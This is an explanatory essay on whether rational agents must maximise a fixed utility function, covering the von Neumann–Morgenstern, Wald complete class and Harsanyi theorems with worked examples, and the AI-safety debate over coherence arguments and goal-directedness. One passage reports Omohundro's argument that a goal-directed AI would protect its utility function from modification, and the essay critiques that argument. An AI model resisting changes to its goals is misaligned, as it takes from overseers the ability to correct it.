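# Must a rational agent maximise a fixed utility function?

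## What it means to maximise a fixed utility function

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. Many people take their idea of the ideal chooser from expected utility theory, the orthodox account of rational choice. Suppose a nurse has been offered a senior post in another city. She wants the post, but she also wants to stay near her ageing father, who lives alone, and her decision changes from one evening to the next. If she were the ideal chooser, she would not waver. She would have one scale that gave a number to every way her life might go, she would choose the option with the highest average score, and the scale would stay the same from day to day. Several theorems seem to prove that anyone who departs from this pattern wastes something she could have kept. The questions are whether they do prove this, and whether an agent that stays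 divided, as the nurse is, is making a mistake.

An outcome is a way things may turn out, such as a happy year in the new city. A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes. Taking the post might be a lottery with a 70 per cent chance of a happy year and a 30 per cent chance of a lonely one. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, higher for what the agent prefers. The expected utility of a lottery is the average of those numbers weighted by probability, p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + …. If the happy year has utility 10 and the lonely year 0, the post has an expected utility of 7, which is higher than that of a guaranteed outcome with utility 6. An expected utility maximiser always chooses an available option with the highest expected utility. Since one choice usually leads to others, the theory also needs policies. A policy is a complete plan with an action for every possible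 observation, such as taking the post, then coming home if the father falls ill and otherwise staying two years.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

In 1944, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern removed the need to assume that a utility function exists. That would seem a large assumption, since people don't find numbers attached to outcomes such as living near their father. Von Neumann and Morgenstern started instead from preferences between lotteries and worked out four axioms that those preferences must satisfy for a suitable utility function to exist. A traveller with three possible holidays can illustrate the axioms.

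Completeness requires that, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. If the traveller can't compare Cardiff with Bangkok, their preferences violate this condition.

Transitivity requires, for example, that if an agent likes Cardiff at least as much as Bangkok, and Bangkok at least as much as Amsterdam, she likes Cardiff at least as much as Amsterdam.

Continuity means that if an option ranks between two others, some gamble on those two is exactly as good as that option. If a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, for example, then some gamble between Cardiff and Amsterdam is exactly as good for the traveller as Bangkok for certain.

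Independence means that mixing the same third lottery into two options leaves the preference between them unchanged. If she prefers Cardiff to Bangkok, she also prefers a coin toss between Cardiff and a week at home to a coin toss between Bangkok and a week at home.

Each axiom has critics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out the usual defence of transitivity, the money pump. A traveller who prefers Bangkok to Amsterdam, Cardiff to Bangkok and Amsterdam to Cardiff will swap Amsterdam for Bangkok, then Bangkok for Cardiff, and then pay a little to swap Cardiff for Amsterdam. She is back where she began, with less money. Continuity seems wrong to people who say they would never risk death for ten dollars, yet the same people would accept the small risk of being killed crossing a road to pick up a ten-dollar bill.

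Completeness is harder to defend, and the case for it depends largely on what a preference is. If a preference is a disposition to choose, completeness holds automatically, because the traveller has to end up somewhere. Most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that explains the choice. On that view, it is debatable whether everyone must have a judgement on, say, whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more to reach the age of sixty. Later sections discuss theories that drop completeness and others that drop independence. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2022) gives a broader list of challenges: infinite or unbounded value, incommensurable goods, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk.

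Suppose, though, that the traveller satisfies all four axioms. The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy them if and only if some utility function exists such that the agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. The proof constructs this function by assigning 0 to Amsterdam, the worst outcome, and 1 to Cardiff, the best. By continuity, some gamble between those two is exactly as good as Bangkok. If that gamble has a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, Bangkok's utility is 3/4. By independence, Bangkok can be replaced with this gamble in any lottery. A coin toss between Bangkok and Amsterdam then becomes a 3/8 chance of Cardiff and a 5/8 chance of Amsterdam, and 3/8 is also the coin toss's expected utility. Any lottery reduces in this way to a single chance of Cardiff equal to its expected utility, and the traveller prefers whichever lottery gives her the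 higher chance.

The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. If Amsterdam were at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok would have to be at 4, and the new numbers would describe the same preferences. Preferences fix a utility function except for its scale and zero point, which are as arbitrary as those of Celsius and Fahrenheit. This creates a problem for adding different people's utilities together. Two travellers may have identical preferences over every lottery even if one would love Cardiff and the other would find it only the least bad option. The theorem doesn't determine how many units of the first traveller's utility equal one unit of the second's.

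Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem also does not show that an agent is worse off for breaking an axiom. Writers often cite it as proof that any agent who doesn't maximise expected utility will pursue a dominated strategy, meaning one that is worse by the agent's own preferences than another it could have followed. *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) argues that neither this theorem nor any of the others usually cited with it makes that claim. The objection is correct about this theorem. The money pump is a separate argument, with its own assumptions about which trades an agent will accept.

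### Three claims in one phrase

Saying that an agent maximises a fixed utility function can mean that the agent's choices fit such a function, that the agent decides what to do by consulting one, or that the function stays the same over time. People confuse these claims, but von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem supports only the first. A cat choosing where to sleep could satisfy the theorem's four axioms without multiplying probabilities by utilities.

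In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah distinguished between fitting a utility function and containing one. He argued that we can't conclude that a system has goals just because its behaviour fits some utility function. We have much better grounds for that conclusion if the system maximises a function explicitly represented inside it, because a function that a system can store must be fairly simple, and simple functions tend to produce behaviour that looks goal-directed.

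The claim that the function stays the same needs a further argument. All four axioms concern preferences that an agent holds at one time. A nurse can satisfy them on Monday with a function that favours the post and on Tuesday with one that favours her father. She may well lose by the change if she paid a deposit on a flat on Monday, but the axioms don't rule it out. Stephen Omohundro gives the best-known argument for permanence in *The Basic AI Drives*. He argues that a system with goals will try to be rational, will condense its goals into a utility function, and will then protect that function from modification, since a future self with other goals would serve the present ones badly. As Shah pointed out, Omohundro assumes that the system already has goals. His argument therefore cannot show that an agent must come to have a fixed utility function whatever it was like to begin with.

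### Why the outcomes have to be specified

Even the modest claim about fit turns out to be empty until someone says what the outcomes are. Take any policy whatever. Let the outcomes be complete histories, that is, everything the agent has observed and done up to a given moment. Now define a utility function U(h, a) that equals 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise. The policy scores 1 at every step, any departure from it scores less, and so the policy maximises U perfectly. (Where the agent's career can end early, the definition needs a small repair. The score must stay at 0 for good after the first departure, or else the agent could gain by departing once in order to last longer.)

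Shah used this construction, which he did not invent, to show that even behaviour without any apparent goal can count as maximising expected utility. His examples are a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with "A", and an agent that follows a table of actions filled in at random. The construction makes all of them expected utility maximisers, and no trader could exploit them, yet it is odd to credit the twitching robot with preferences. The construction leaves out lotteries, which give the axioms most of their force. If each action leads to one known history, the axioms require only a transitive ranking, and ranking whatever the agent did above whatever it did not do meets that requirement.

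The traveller who went round in a circle shows that whether a utility function fits someone's choices depends on how we define the outcomes. If an outcome is a destination plus the money left over, and more money is better, then no utility function fits her trades, because she paid to end up where she started. If an outcome is instead a complete record of trading, then a function that gives 1 to her exact record and 0 to all others fits the same trades perfectly. We can call her trades wasteful only if we count "Amsterdam, after three swaps" and "Amsterdam, after none" as the same outcome.

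Philosophers knew of this worry long before Shah, since almost any apparent violation of an axiom disappears if the options are described in enough detail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two responses. One is to restrict what counts as a difference between outcomes, either by balancing how well a description fits the agent's attitudes against how simple it is, or by considering what an agent can reasonably care about. The other is to accept that every agent fits the theory and treat it as a way of organising an agent's beliefs and desires. Under the second response, the theory can still describe agents, but no agent could fail to meet its standards.

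*A simple toy coherence theorem* (2024), the main reply to Shah, restricts the utility function to final states. It concerns a world without chance, where an agent moves from state to state and only the state at the end has any value. Suppose that every state is reachable from every other at each step, and consider the policy of always staying put. An agent that starts in state X could have gone to any other state, so X must be at least as valuable as all the others. The same holds for every starting state, so all the final states must be equally valuable, and the policy fits no utility function that distinguishes between them. In general, the excluded policies are exactly those whose choices contradict one another along a chain that links all the final states. Requiring an agent to maximise a simple function over outcomes therefore still rules out a great deal of behaviour.

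The toy theorem rules out no policy if value may also attach to states along the way, since any policy is then optimal for some assignment of values, as the post concedes. It also rules out nothing on a map where each state can arise from only one earlier state, for example because every state includes a full memory of the route. The agent then never faces the same pair of options from two different places, so it cannot contradict itself. The theorem also leaves out uncertainty, which the post calls its most important limitation.

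Ronny Fernandez (2019), in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, granted that the twitching robot maximises a utility function but asked whether this is a good way to predict it. A short program that prints "twitch" over and over predicts the robot at least as well as a far longer one that models the whole world and selects the action whose consequences match those of the robot's actual twitches. He proposed that a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts it treats it as an expected utility maximiser. Shah objected that this proves too much, because for many people without technical knowledge, the best available model of a laptop is that it is pursuing some goal. The objection is fair if "best" means best for a particular observer. It is weaker against the version about the shortest program, which does not depend on what the observer knows.

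*Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) also disagrees with Shah, though its title refers to a force, whereas older arguments claimed a proof. The two sides disagree less about the logic than all these titles suggest. Shah accepted that the theorem can be more interesting when outcomes are states of the world, and his critics accept that it is trivial when outcomes are unrestricted histories. They still disagree about which list of outcomes suits a given agent, which no theorem determines.

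### Pareto efficiency and the separating hyperplane

The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms are fairly demanding, and a sceptic can reject them one at a time. Another family of proofs starts from a premise that is harder to refuse, namely that an agent should not pass up something that is better in one respect and worse in none. An option is Pareto-efficient when no other option is at least as good by every standard counted and better by one. (When the standards are the possible states of the world, statisticians use the word "admissible".)

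The table scores each of the nurse's options from 0 to 10 by two standards, her career and her father's care. The last column adds the two scores with equal weights.

| Option | Career | Father | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in her present job | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| Stay and take extra shifts | 4 | 9 | 13 |
| Take the post and commute | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Take the post and move | 10 | 2 | 12 |

Each option can be drawn as a dot, with its score for career on the horizontal axis and its score for her father on the vertical. None of the four dots lies above and to the right of another, and each is Pareto-efficient among the four. Lotteries between options can also be drawn, using their average scores. A coin toss between staying and commuting is halfway between those two dots, at 5 for career and 9 for father. It is better than the extra shifts on career and equal on her father, so the extra shifts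 are no longer efficient. All the possible lotteries together form a solid triangle whose corners are staying, commuting and moving. The triangle is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays within it.

By the separating hyperplane theorem, if two convex sets in a plane do not overlap, there is a straight line with one set on each side. In three dimensions the line becomes a flat sheet, and in more dimensions it is called a hyperplane. Here one set is the triangle of attainable points. The other is the region above and to the right of commuting, which contains every point better than (8, 8) by both standards. The two cannot overlap, since an attainable point in that region would make commuting inefficient. So a straight line through (8, 8) separates them.

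The weights come from the line, whose equation has the form a × career + b × father = c. Every attainable point gives a total of c or less, and commuting gives exactly c, so commuting maximises a weighted sum of the two scores. Neither a nor b can be negative, because the region of better points extends without limit to the right and upwards, and a line with a negative weight would cut through it. In the nurse's case many lines work, because commuting has the highest total for any ratio of a to b between 1:3 and 3:1. No positive weights make the extra shifts the best option, because they beat staying only if b is less than 2a and beat commuting only if b is more than 4a.

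Conversely, an option that maximises a weighted sum with all weights positive must be efficient, since anything better by one standard and no worse by the other would have a larger sum. But some efficient options maximise a weighted sum only if one weight is zero. If the attainable set has a curved edge, for example, its highest point is efficient and the tangent there is level, which gives career a weight of zero. With finitely many options and their lotteries, every efficient option maximises a sum with all weights positive.

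If the nurse avoids waste, an observer can find weights that fit her choice, even if she never thought of weights. But the proof relied on lotteries to fill in the triangle. With only the four dots, the extra shifts waste nothing but maximise no weighted sum. If the nurse chooses efficiently from a different set of options next spring, another line will fit that choice, but the geometry gives no reason for it to have the same slope as the first.

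## The complete class theorem and what it assumes

The nurse's two standards were her career and her father's care. In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald studied choices in which the standards are the possible states of the world and the weights turn out to be probabilities. Wald (1947), in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, considered the rules that minimise average loss for some assignment of probabilities to the states. He proved that, under "some weak conditions", for every other rule there is one of these that does at least as well in every state.

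Many statisticians avoid assigning probabilities to quantities such as the true effect of a drug. Rougier (2017), in *Statistical Decision Theory*, explains that they instead choose between methods by rejecting any that another method outperforms, a policy he finds hard to disagree with. By Wald's theorem, each remaining method is one that someone who did assign such probabilities could have chosen.

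Abram Demski thinks the theorem is a better foundation for decision theory than the money pump (*Complete Class*, 2018). A money pump shows what a trader could do to an agent in a series of deals, but the agent may never meet such a trader. Wald's argument concerns the decision the agent actually faces and offers a better rule for making it. Demski rebuilt the theorem to see which of its assumptions are weakest and what happens without them.

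### States, rules and risks

A commuter must decide whether to take an umbrella to work. A state is a way the world may be, here rain or a dry day. An observation is what the agent learns before acting, here a forecast of rain or of dry weather. The forecast is right 80 per cent of the time in either state. A decision rule is the same thing as a policy, and it may call for a lottery over actions. A loss is a utility with its sign reversed, so it measures how bad an action is in a given state. The loss is 10 for going without an umbrella in the rain, 2 for carrying one on a dry day, and 0 for the other two combinations.

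The risk of a rule in a state is its average loss there, taken over the observations that the agent might make:

R(θ, δ) = Σₓ P(x | θ) L(θ, δ(x)),

where θ is the state, δ the rule and x the observation. If the commuter follows the forecast and it rains, there is a 20 per cent chance that the forecast was wrong and she gets soaked, so her risk is 0.2 × 10 = 2. On a dry day it is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. There are four rules without any randomness.

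| Rule | Risk in rain | Risk on a dry day |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the umbrella | 0 | 2 |
| Never take it | 10 | 0 |
| Follow the forecast | 2 | 0.4 |
| Contradict the forecast | 8 | 1.6 |

One rule dominates another if its risk is no higher in any state and lower in at least one. A rule is admissible if no rule dominates it. Following the forecast dominates contradicting it, so contradicting it is inadmissible. The other three rules are admissible. A complete class is a set of rules such that every rule outside the set is dominated by some rule inside it. (Wald's 1947 result concerned an "essentially" complete class, in which the rule inside need only be at least as good as the one outside.) An agent who wants to avoid dominated rules can ignore every rule outside a complete class.

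Rougier warns that an admissible rule does not necessarily improve on an inadmissible one. Always taking the umbrella is admissible, but on dry days it does worse than contradicting the forecast, which is inadmissible. Statisticians sometimes defend an inadmissible method because, although they know that some other method beats it, they don't know which one.

### The theorem for finitely many states

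A prior is a list of probabilities π₁, …, πₙ that an agent assigns to the states before it observes anything. The Bayes risk of a rule δ is its average risk under the prior, π₁R(θ₁, δ) + … + πₙR(θₙ, δ), and a Bayes rule for that prior minimises this average. The theorem is that, when there are finitely many states, observations and actions, every admissible rule is a Bayes rule for some prior, and the Bayes rules form a complete class.

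The lecture notes *Bayes Methods and Elementary Decision Theory* refer the reader to a picture as their whole proof that admissible rules are Bayes. The picture is the triangle from the nurse's example, turned round so that lower is better. Each rule is a point whose coordinates are its risks in the n states, and lotteries between rules again make the attainable set convex.

If a rule with risks r* is admissible, no attainable point is better than r*, so the separating hyperplane theorem applies as it did in the nurse's case. It gives numbers w₁, …, wₙ, not all zero, for which no attainable point has a lower weighted sum of risks, w₁r₁ + … + wₙrₙ, than r*.

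None of these numbers can be negative, for the same reason as before. Dividing each by their total makes them add up to 1, so they form a prior. No attainable point has a lower weighted sum than r*, so the admissible rule is a Bayes rule for that prior.

To show that the Bayes rules form a complete class, we start with any rule that is not Bayes, which must be inadmissible. Among the attainable points that are no worse than this rule in any state, we pick the one with the lowest total risk. Nothing dominates this point, since any point that did would also have been eligible and would have had a lower total. The point is therefore admissible, which makes it a Bayes rule, and it dominates the rule we started with.

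In the umbrella example, let p be the prior probability of rain. Following the forecast has a Bayes risk of 2p + 0.4(1 − p). Always taking the umbrella has a risk of 2(1 − p), which is lower only if p is above 4/9. Never taking it has a risk of 10p, which is lower only if p is below 1/21. So following the forecast is optimal for every prior from 1/21 to 4/9 (about 5 to 44 per cent). The theorem guarantees at least one such prior. If the commuter instead takes the umbrella after a forecast of rain and tosses a coin after a dry one, her risk is 1 if it rains and 1.2 if it doesn't, and her rule is optimal only when p is 4/9.

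A prior also determines what to do after each observation. Rougier proves that an agent can find a Bayes rule by updating its probabilities and minimising expected loss for each observation separately. Taking the umbrella is worthwhile when the updated probability of rain is above 1/6, the point at which the two expected losses are equal (10 × 1/6 = 2 × 5/6). If the prior is 1/4, a forecast of rain raises the probability to 4/7 and a dry forecast lowers it to 1/13, so the commuter should follow the forecast. If the prior is 4/9, a dry forecast lowers the probability to exactly 1/6, and she is indifferent between taking the umbrella and leaving it.

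### Priors that rule something out

The converse requires a condition on the prior. Duanmu and Roy (2016), in *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk*, state that with finitely many states, every admissible rule is Bayes for some prior. They also state that every rule that is Bayes for a prior with full support, meaning one that gives no state probability zero, is admissible. This second result holds for the same reason that positive weights guaranteed the nurse an efficient option.

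A Bayes rule can be inadmissible if the prior lacks full support. Suppose the commuter could also carry two umbrellas, with a loss of 0 in the rain and 4 on a dry day. If she is certain of rain, carrying two umbrellas every day is a Bayes rule, tied with carrying one. It is also inadmissible, because carrying one is just as good in the rain and has a smaller loss on a dry day.

Prior probabilities of zero can also leave a Bayes rule partly undetermined. Hoff (2013), in *Bayes estimators*, considers someone who sees n tosses of a coin and estimates how often it lands heads, with a prior that puts probability one half on "always" and one half on "never". A Bayes estimator must equal 0 after no heads and 1 after all heads. It can take any value after a mixture of heads and tails, because the prior gives such a result zero probability. Many estimators are therefore Bayes for this prior, and some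 may dominate others.

Some admissible rules are not Bayes rules for any prior with full support. Demski at first claimed that the admissible rules are exactly the Bayes rules for such priors, but a commenter called jessicata found a counterexample. You must name a probability q that a coin will land heads, and you lose (1 − q)² if it does and q² if it does not. Always answering q = 0 is admissible, since no other answer is as good when the coin lands tails. But anyone who gives heads a positive probability does better on average by naming that probability. So q = 0 is a Bayes rule only for a prior that gives heads zero probability. The curved edge has a level tangent at q = 0, a case the nurse's example left out.

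Demski accepted the counterexample and edited the post. His original claim holds if the agent mixes only finitely many deterministic rules. *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* (Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser, 2021) quotes this result from the earlier literature. Rougier states the theorem with a positive prior for any finite set of states, and his version also needs the restriction to finitely many deterministic rules.

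### Infinitely many states

Most problems in statistics have infinitely many states, since an unknown quantity can usually take any value in some range. Wald could extend the theorem to such problems only under strong conditions. The states and the rules had to form compact spaces (roughly, closed and bounded ones), and risks had to vary continuously. Duanmu and Roy point out that one of the most familiar problems in statistics doesn't meet these conditions.

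In that problem, a scientist measures an unknown quantity θ once. The reading scatters around θ with a variance of 1, θ may be any number, and the loss is the square of the error. Using the reading as the estimate has a risk of 1 whatever θ is. This rule is admissible, but it isn't Bayes for any prior. Hoff gives a theorem that explains why the rule isn't Bayes. With squared-error loss, an estimator that is right on average for every θ can be Bayes only if its Bayes risk is zero, and here the Bayes risk is 1 for every prior.

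The rule is a limit of Bayes rules, though. If the scientist's prior is a bell curve centred on zero with variance 9, the Bayes rule is to report 0.9 times the reading. With a variance of 99 the factor is 0.99, and it approaches 1 without reaching it as the prior spreads out. Statisticians have proved that in many problems every admissible rule is a limit of Bayes rules. But some of these limits are inadmissible. When a scientist estimates three or more quantities at once, reporting all the readings is still a limit of Bayes rules, but Charles Stein showed that another rule dominates it.

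Another repair is to allow an "improper" prior that spreads its weight evenly over the whole number line and so has an infinite total. Reporting the reading is optimal under this prior. But an improper prior is not a probability distribution, and Duanmu and Roy note that such priors lead to paradoxes of their own.

A more recent repair keeps the prior's total weight at 1 but allows infinitesimal weights, which are above zero but smaller than every positive ordinary number. Systems of arithmetic that contain such numbers are called nonstandard. Duanmu and colleagues proved that a rule is admissible if and only if it is Bayes, among ordinary rules, for a nonstandard prior that gives every state a positive weight, possibly an infinitesimal one. Their proof assumes almost nothing about the problem beyond finite risks and the freedom to mix rules.

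In the coin prediction, for example, the prior can give heads an infinitesimal probability ε. The answer q = 0 has expected loss ε, and any other answer q has expected loss ε − 2εq + q². The second loss is lower only if q is below 2ε, and no positive ordinary number is that small. So 0 is the best ordinary answer, even though the prior doesn't rule heads out.

Wald's link between avoiding waste and having a prior holds in full if the prior can include infinitesimal probabilities. With only ordinary probabilities, an agent facing infinitely many possible states can follow an admissible rule, meaning one that wastes nothing, without maximising expected utility. In some problems, no rule is admissible. For example, if an agent must name a number above 0 and no higher than 1 and then pay that amount, it would always have done better to name half that number.

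### What the proof takes for granted

The theorem still holds in the finite case, which might be all that an agent with limited memory ever needs. But its proof assumes a numerical loss for every action in every state. Carlsmith (2022), in *On expected utility, part 4*, lists this first among the theorem's weaknesses as an argument for maximising expected utility. Because the theorem assumes utilities and derives only probabilities, it cannot show that an agent must have utilities.

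Demski tries to derive the numbers rather than take them as given. He assumes only that the agent can rank its options, including lotteries, within each state, and then applies the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem to obtain a utility function for each state. This reintroduces all four axioms, including completeness, but only for comparisons within a single state.

The proof also relies on mixing, which means choosing between acts at random. Demski's example has two possible worlds and four acts, scored this time by utility, so that higher is better. One of the acts is dominated by all the others. Of the remaining three, a safe act is worth 2 in both worlds, one risky act is worth 1 in the first world and 10 in the second, and the other risky act is worth 10 in the first and 1 in the second. Neither risky act dominates the safe one. Yet no prior favours the safe act, because whatever the probabilities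 are, one of the risky acts has an expected utility of at least 5.5. Tossing a fair coin to choose between the risky acts has an expected utility of 5.5 in both worlds, so once mixing is allowed, the safe act is dominated.

But 5.5 is an average over the two sides of the coin. Whichever world is real, the agent who tosses has an even chance of getting 1, less than the 2 she could have had for certain. The toss is better in each world only if she already values lotteries at their expected utility. As Carlsmith puts it, the theorem is really about not throwing away expected utility for free. He thinks the assumption that she values lotteries this way is hard to avoid, since the proof depends on the attainable set being convex.

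Demski offers only a sketch of how to avoid it. He treats the coin as part of the world, so that each state divides into one where it lands heads and one where it lands tails. A violation of independence then becomes a kind of waste. Suppose the traveller from the last section prefers Cardiff to Bangkok, but would rather toss a coin between Bangkok and a week at home than between Cardiff and a week at home. If the coin sends her on the trip, she gets the city she likes less, and otherwise she stays at home whichever toss she chose. Switching to the toss with Cardiff would improve one state and harm none. To avoid assuming continuity as well, Demski uses a theorem by Marcus Pivato on preferences that can be split into separate parts, though this means some utilities may be infinite.

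The sketch solves only part of the problem. If the coin's outcome is part of the state of the world, Demski's example has four states, and in two of them the coin toss gives 1 while the safe act gives 2, so the toss no longer dominates. To rule out the safe act, the agent must still prefer, within each of the original worlds, an even chance of 1 or 10 to a certain 2, so the argument still has to assume preferences over lotteries. The argument about the traveller also assumes that what she thinks of Bangkok if the coin lands heads doesn't depend on what she would have got if it had landed tails, and a person who feels regret might deny that.

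The forecast's 80 per cent is another probability that the argument assumes. Demski finds it strange to assume probabilities in an argument that agents should use them, and he removes them by making the forecast's errors part of the state. The umbrella problem then has four states, because the day can be rainy or dry and the forecast can be right or wrong. Following the forecast gives a loss of 10 if it is wrong on a rainy day, 2 if it is wrong on a dry day, and 0 if it is right. Contradicting it gives a loss of 10 if it is right on a rainy day, 2 if it is right on a dry day, and 0 if it is wrong.

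Demski says that this loses no expressive power, and the theorem still holds. In the umbrella example, however, it no longer excludes any rule the commuter could follow. Contradicting the forecast is better in the two states where the forecast is wrong, so no other rule dominates it, and it is optimal under a prior that makes forecasts usually wrong. Every other rule, including every randomised one, is also admissible, because a change that helps her in one state always hurts her in another.

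Carlsmith makes a similar point with an example that Katja Grace suggested. Suppose a man sitting at his desk is thinking of stabbing a pencil into his eye. In one of the worlds that look just like his own up to that moment, watching gods will reward him enormously if he does it. Any other policy does worse in that world, so the stabbing is admissible. If enough strange worlds are included, any behaviour is admissible, just as any behaviour maximises some utility function over complete histories. The theorem doesn't specify which states to count or how observations bear on them, so someone has to decide both.

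The commuter's umbrella also has no effect on the weather. When acts do influence the state, comparing them state by state can be a mistake. A student might take "I pass" and "I fail" as the states and notice that in both, staying in bed is more pleasant than revising. Staying in bed then dominates, but only because the comparison ignores that revising makes passing more likely. She can fix this by choosing states that her decision does not affect, such as "I would pass if and only if I revised", but it is less clear that this is always possible. In the discussion under Demski's post, participants consider, without settling, whether dominance arguments fail once an agent takes proper account of what it controls, and whether the theorem makes sense when the states include statements that refer to themselves.

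Finally, the choices reveal only the product of probability and loss. Suppose one commuter gives rain a probability of 1/4 and assigns a loss of 10 to a soaking, while another gives it 1/7 and assigns a loss of 20. Both assign a loss of 2 to carrying an unneeded umbrella. For each of them, the probability-weighted losses from a soaking and from an unneeded umbrella are in the ratio 5 to 3, so they will act alike whatever the forecast is. If the losses are given, as in Wald's problem, this ambiguity does not arise. But if they come from applying the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem inside each state, as Demski suggests, the scale in each state is arbitrary, and any change to it changes the prior. The weight on rain then measures how much rain counts in the decision, which may be because it is likely or because it is unpleasant.

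### Whether the prior explains the choice

The proof starts with a rule that has already been chosen and then finds a prior for it. A commenter on Demski's post objected that this is "a rationalization rather than the actual generation procedure". His example was a bargaining method that always reaches an efficient agreement. The agreement turns out to maximise a weighted sum of the parties' utilities, but the method doesn't start by fixing the weights. He added that the point was also a criticism of Bayesianism. Demski basically agreed and wanted to know what alternative to Bayesian decision theory would result.

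The minimax rule, which Wald himself studied, illustrates the objection. A minimax agent uses no probabilities for the states and chooses the rule whose risk in the worst state is lowest. For the commuter, this means always taking the umbrella after a forecast of rain and taking it with probability 4/9 after a dry one, which gives a risk of about 1.1 in either state. The rule is admissible, so it must be Bayes for some prior, in this case a 4/9 chance of rain. *Bayes Methods and Elementary Decision Theory* has a similar case, in which someone sees one coloured ball and must guess which of two urns it came from. The minimax rule there is Bayes for a prior of 6/11 on the first urn.

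It would be odd to call the 4/9 a belief, because it depends on the losses. If carrying an umbrella on a dry day meant a loss of 4 instead of 2, the minimax agent would choose a different rule, and the prior fitting that rule would be 8/13, even though nothing about the weather had changed. The agent's choices are still consistent with the theorem, because each rule is admissible in its own problem.

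The theorem also doesn't rule out an agent that has beliefs and ignores them. Carlsmith imagines a farmer who cares only about apples. On a normal farm, planting apples yields ten apples and planting carrots yields none. On a strange farm, planting apples yields carrots and planting carrots yields five apples. The farmer is 99 per cent sure that the farm is normal and plants carrots anyway. The expected yield is 0.05 apples, compared with 9.9 from planting apples. But no other policy dominates planting carrots, because none does as well on the strange farm. Pareto efficiency requires only that the farmer's choice maximise expected apples under some prior, which need not be the farmer's own.

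So the objection succeeds against anyone who concludes from the theorem that efficient agents decide by consulting a prior, or that they should act on the one they have. An agent may use a prior to decide. Hoff describes a "pragmatic" Bayesian, who gives more weight to the states that seem more likely and picks the rule with the lowest weighted risk. He shows that this leads to the same choices as updating one's beliefs on each observation and acting on the result. This agent's prior does generate the rule, but the theorem doesn't require agents to choose their rules this way.

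The theorem still rules out some behaviour despite the objection. Given the forecast's accuracy, a forecast of rain makes rain more probable than a dry forecast does, on any prior that isn't certain either way. No prior can therefore favour taking the umbrella only when the forecast is dry, and a commuter who does that could do better, whatever led her to do it. The theorem tests whether an agent's responses to different observations fit together, and in this example it can do so only because the forecast's 80 per cent accuracy was given at the start.

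## Harsanyi's theorem: combining several utility functions into one

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem that puts weights on people, rather than on states of the world as the complete class theorem does. His subject was welfare economics, but the mathematics applies to any agent or group whose parts have their own utility functions. Hänni (2023), in *Harsányi’s Utilitarian Theorem*, suggests a family acting for its members, a country acting for its citizens and a person acting for her own future selves. The nurse is another case, if her ambition and her love for her father each correspond to a ranking of the ways her life might go.

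### The premises and the conclusion

The theorem in Harsanyi (1955), *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, has three premises. A common modern version runs as follows:

1. Each part's preferences over lotteries satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.
2. The preferences of the whole over the same lotteries also satisfy the four axioms.
3. The whole respects unanimity. If every part likes one lottery at least as much as another, so does the whole, and if some part also prefers the first lottery, the whole prefers it too.

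By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, each part then has a utility function uᵢ and the whole has a utility function U. Harsanyi's conclusion is that

U = c + w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ,

where c is a constant and the weights w₁, …, wₙ can all be positive.

Harsanyi's own unanimity premise was weaker, requiring only that the whole be indifferent between two lotteries whenever every part is. Hänni points out that this allows a perverse committee whose utility function is minus the sum of its members'. The committee is indifferent whenever all its members are, but it opposes any preference they all share, which the stronger premise rules out.

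### Why the whole must add

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give a proof that needs little more than a coin toss. Suppose the whole is a household made up of Alice and Bob. Each of them has a worst possible evening, with utility 0, and a best possible evening, with utility 1. The household's utility is 0 when both have their worst evening. The problem is to find the household's utility when Alice goes to a concert, which has utility *a* for her, and Bob plays chess, which has utility *b* for him.

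Compare two ways of using one fair coin. Under the first, heads sends Alice to her concert and Bob to his chess, and tails gives both of them their worst evening. Under the second, heads gives Alice her concert and Bob his worst evening, while tails gives Bob his chess and Alice her worst evening. Alice has an even chance of the concert either way, and Bob has an even chance of chess either way, so both are indifferent. By unanimity the household is indifferent too. Since it maximises expected utility, the two averages must be equal:

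½U(a, b) + ½U(0, 0) = ½U(a, 0) + ½U(0, b).

U(0, 0) is 0, so U(a, b) = U(a, 0) + U(0, b). The household's utility is the sum of a term for Alice and a term for Bob.

We still need to find the size of each term. Because the concert is worth a to Alice, she is indifferent between it and a gamble that gives her best evening with probability a and her worst otherwise. If Bob has his worst evening whatever happens, he is indifferent too. The household must therefore also be indifferent, so U(a, 0) = a × U(1, 0). The same reasoning for Bob gives U(0, b) = b × U(0, 1). Writing v for U(1, 0) and w for U(0, 1), we get the weighted sum U(a, b) = va + wb. Alice's weight v is the household's utility for an evening when she has her best and Bob has his worst.

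This proof assumes that any evening for Alice can be combined with any evening for Bob. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that Harsanyi's proof made the same assumption without stating it. The assumption is harmless when two people go out separately, but the parts of one person often have to share an outcome. For example, the nurse can't both move to the new city for her ambition and stay at home for her father.

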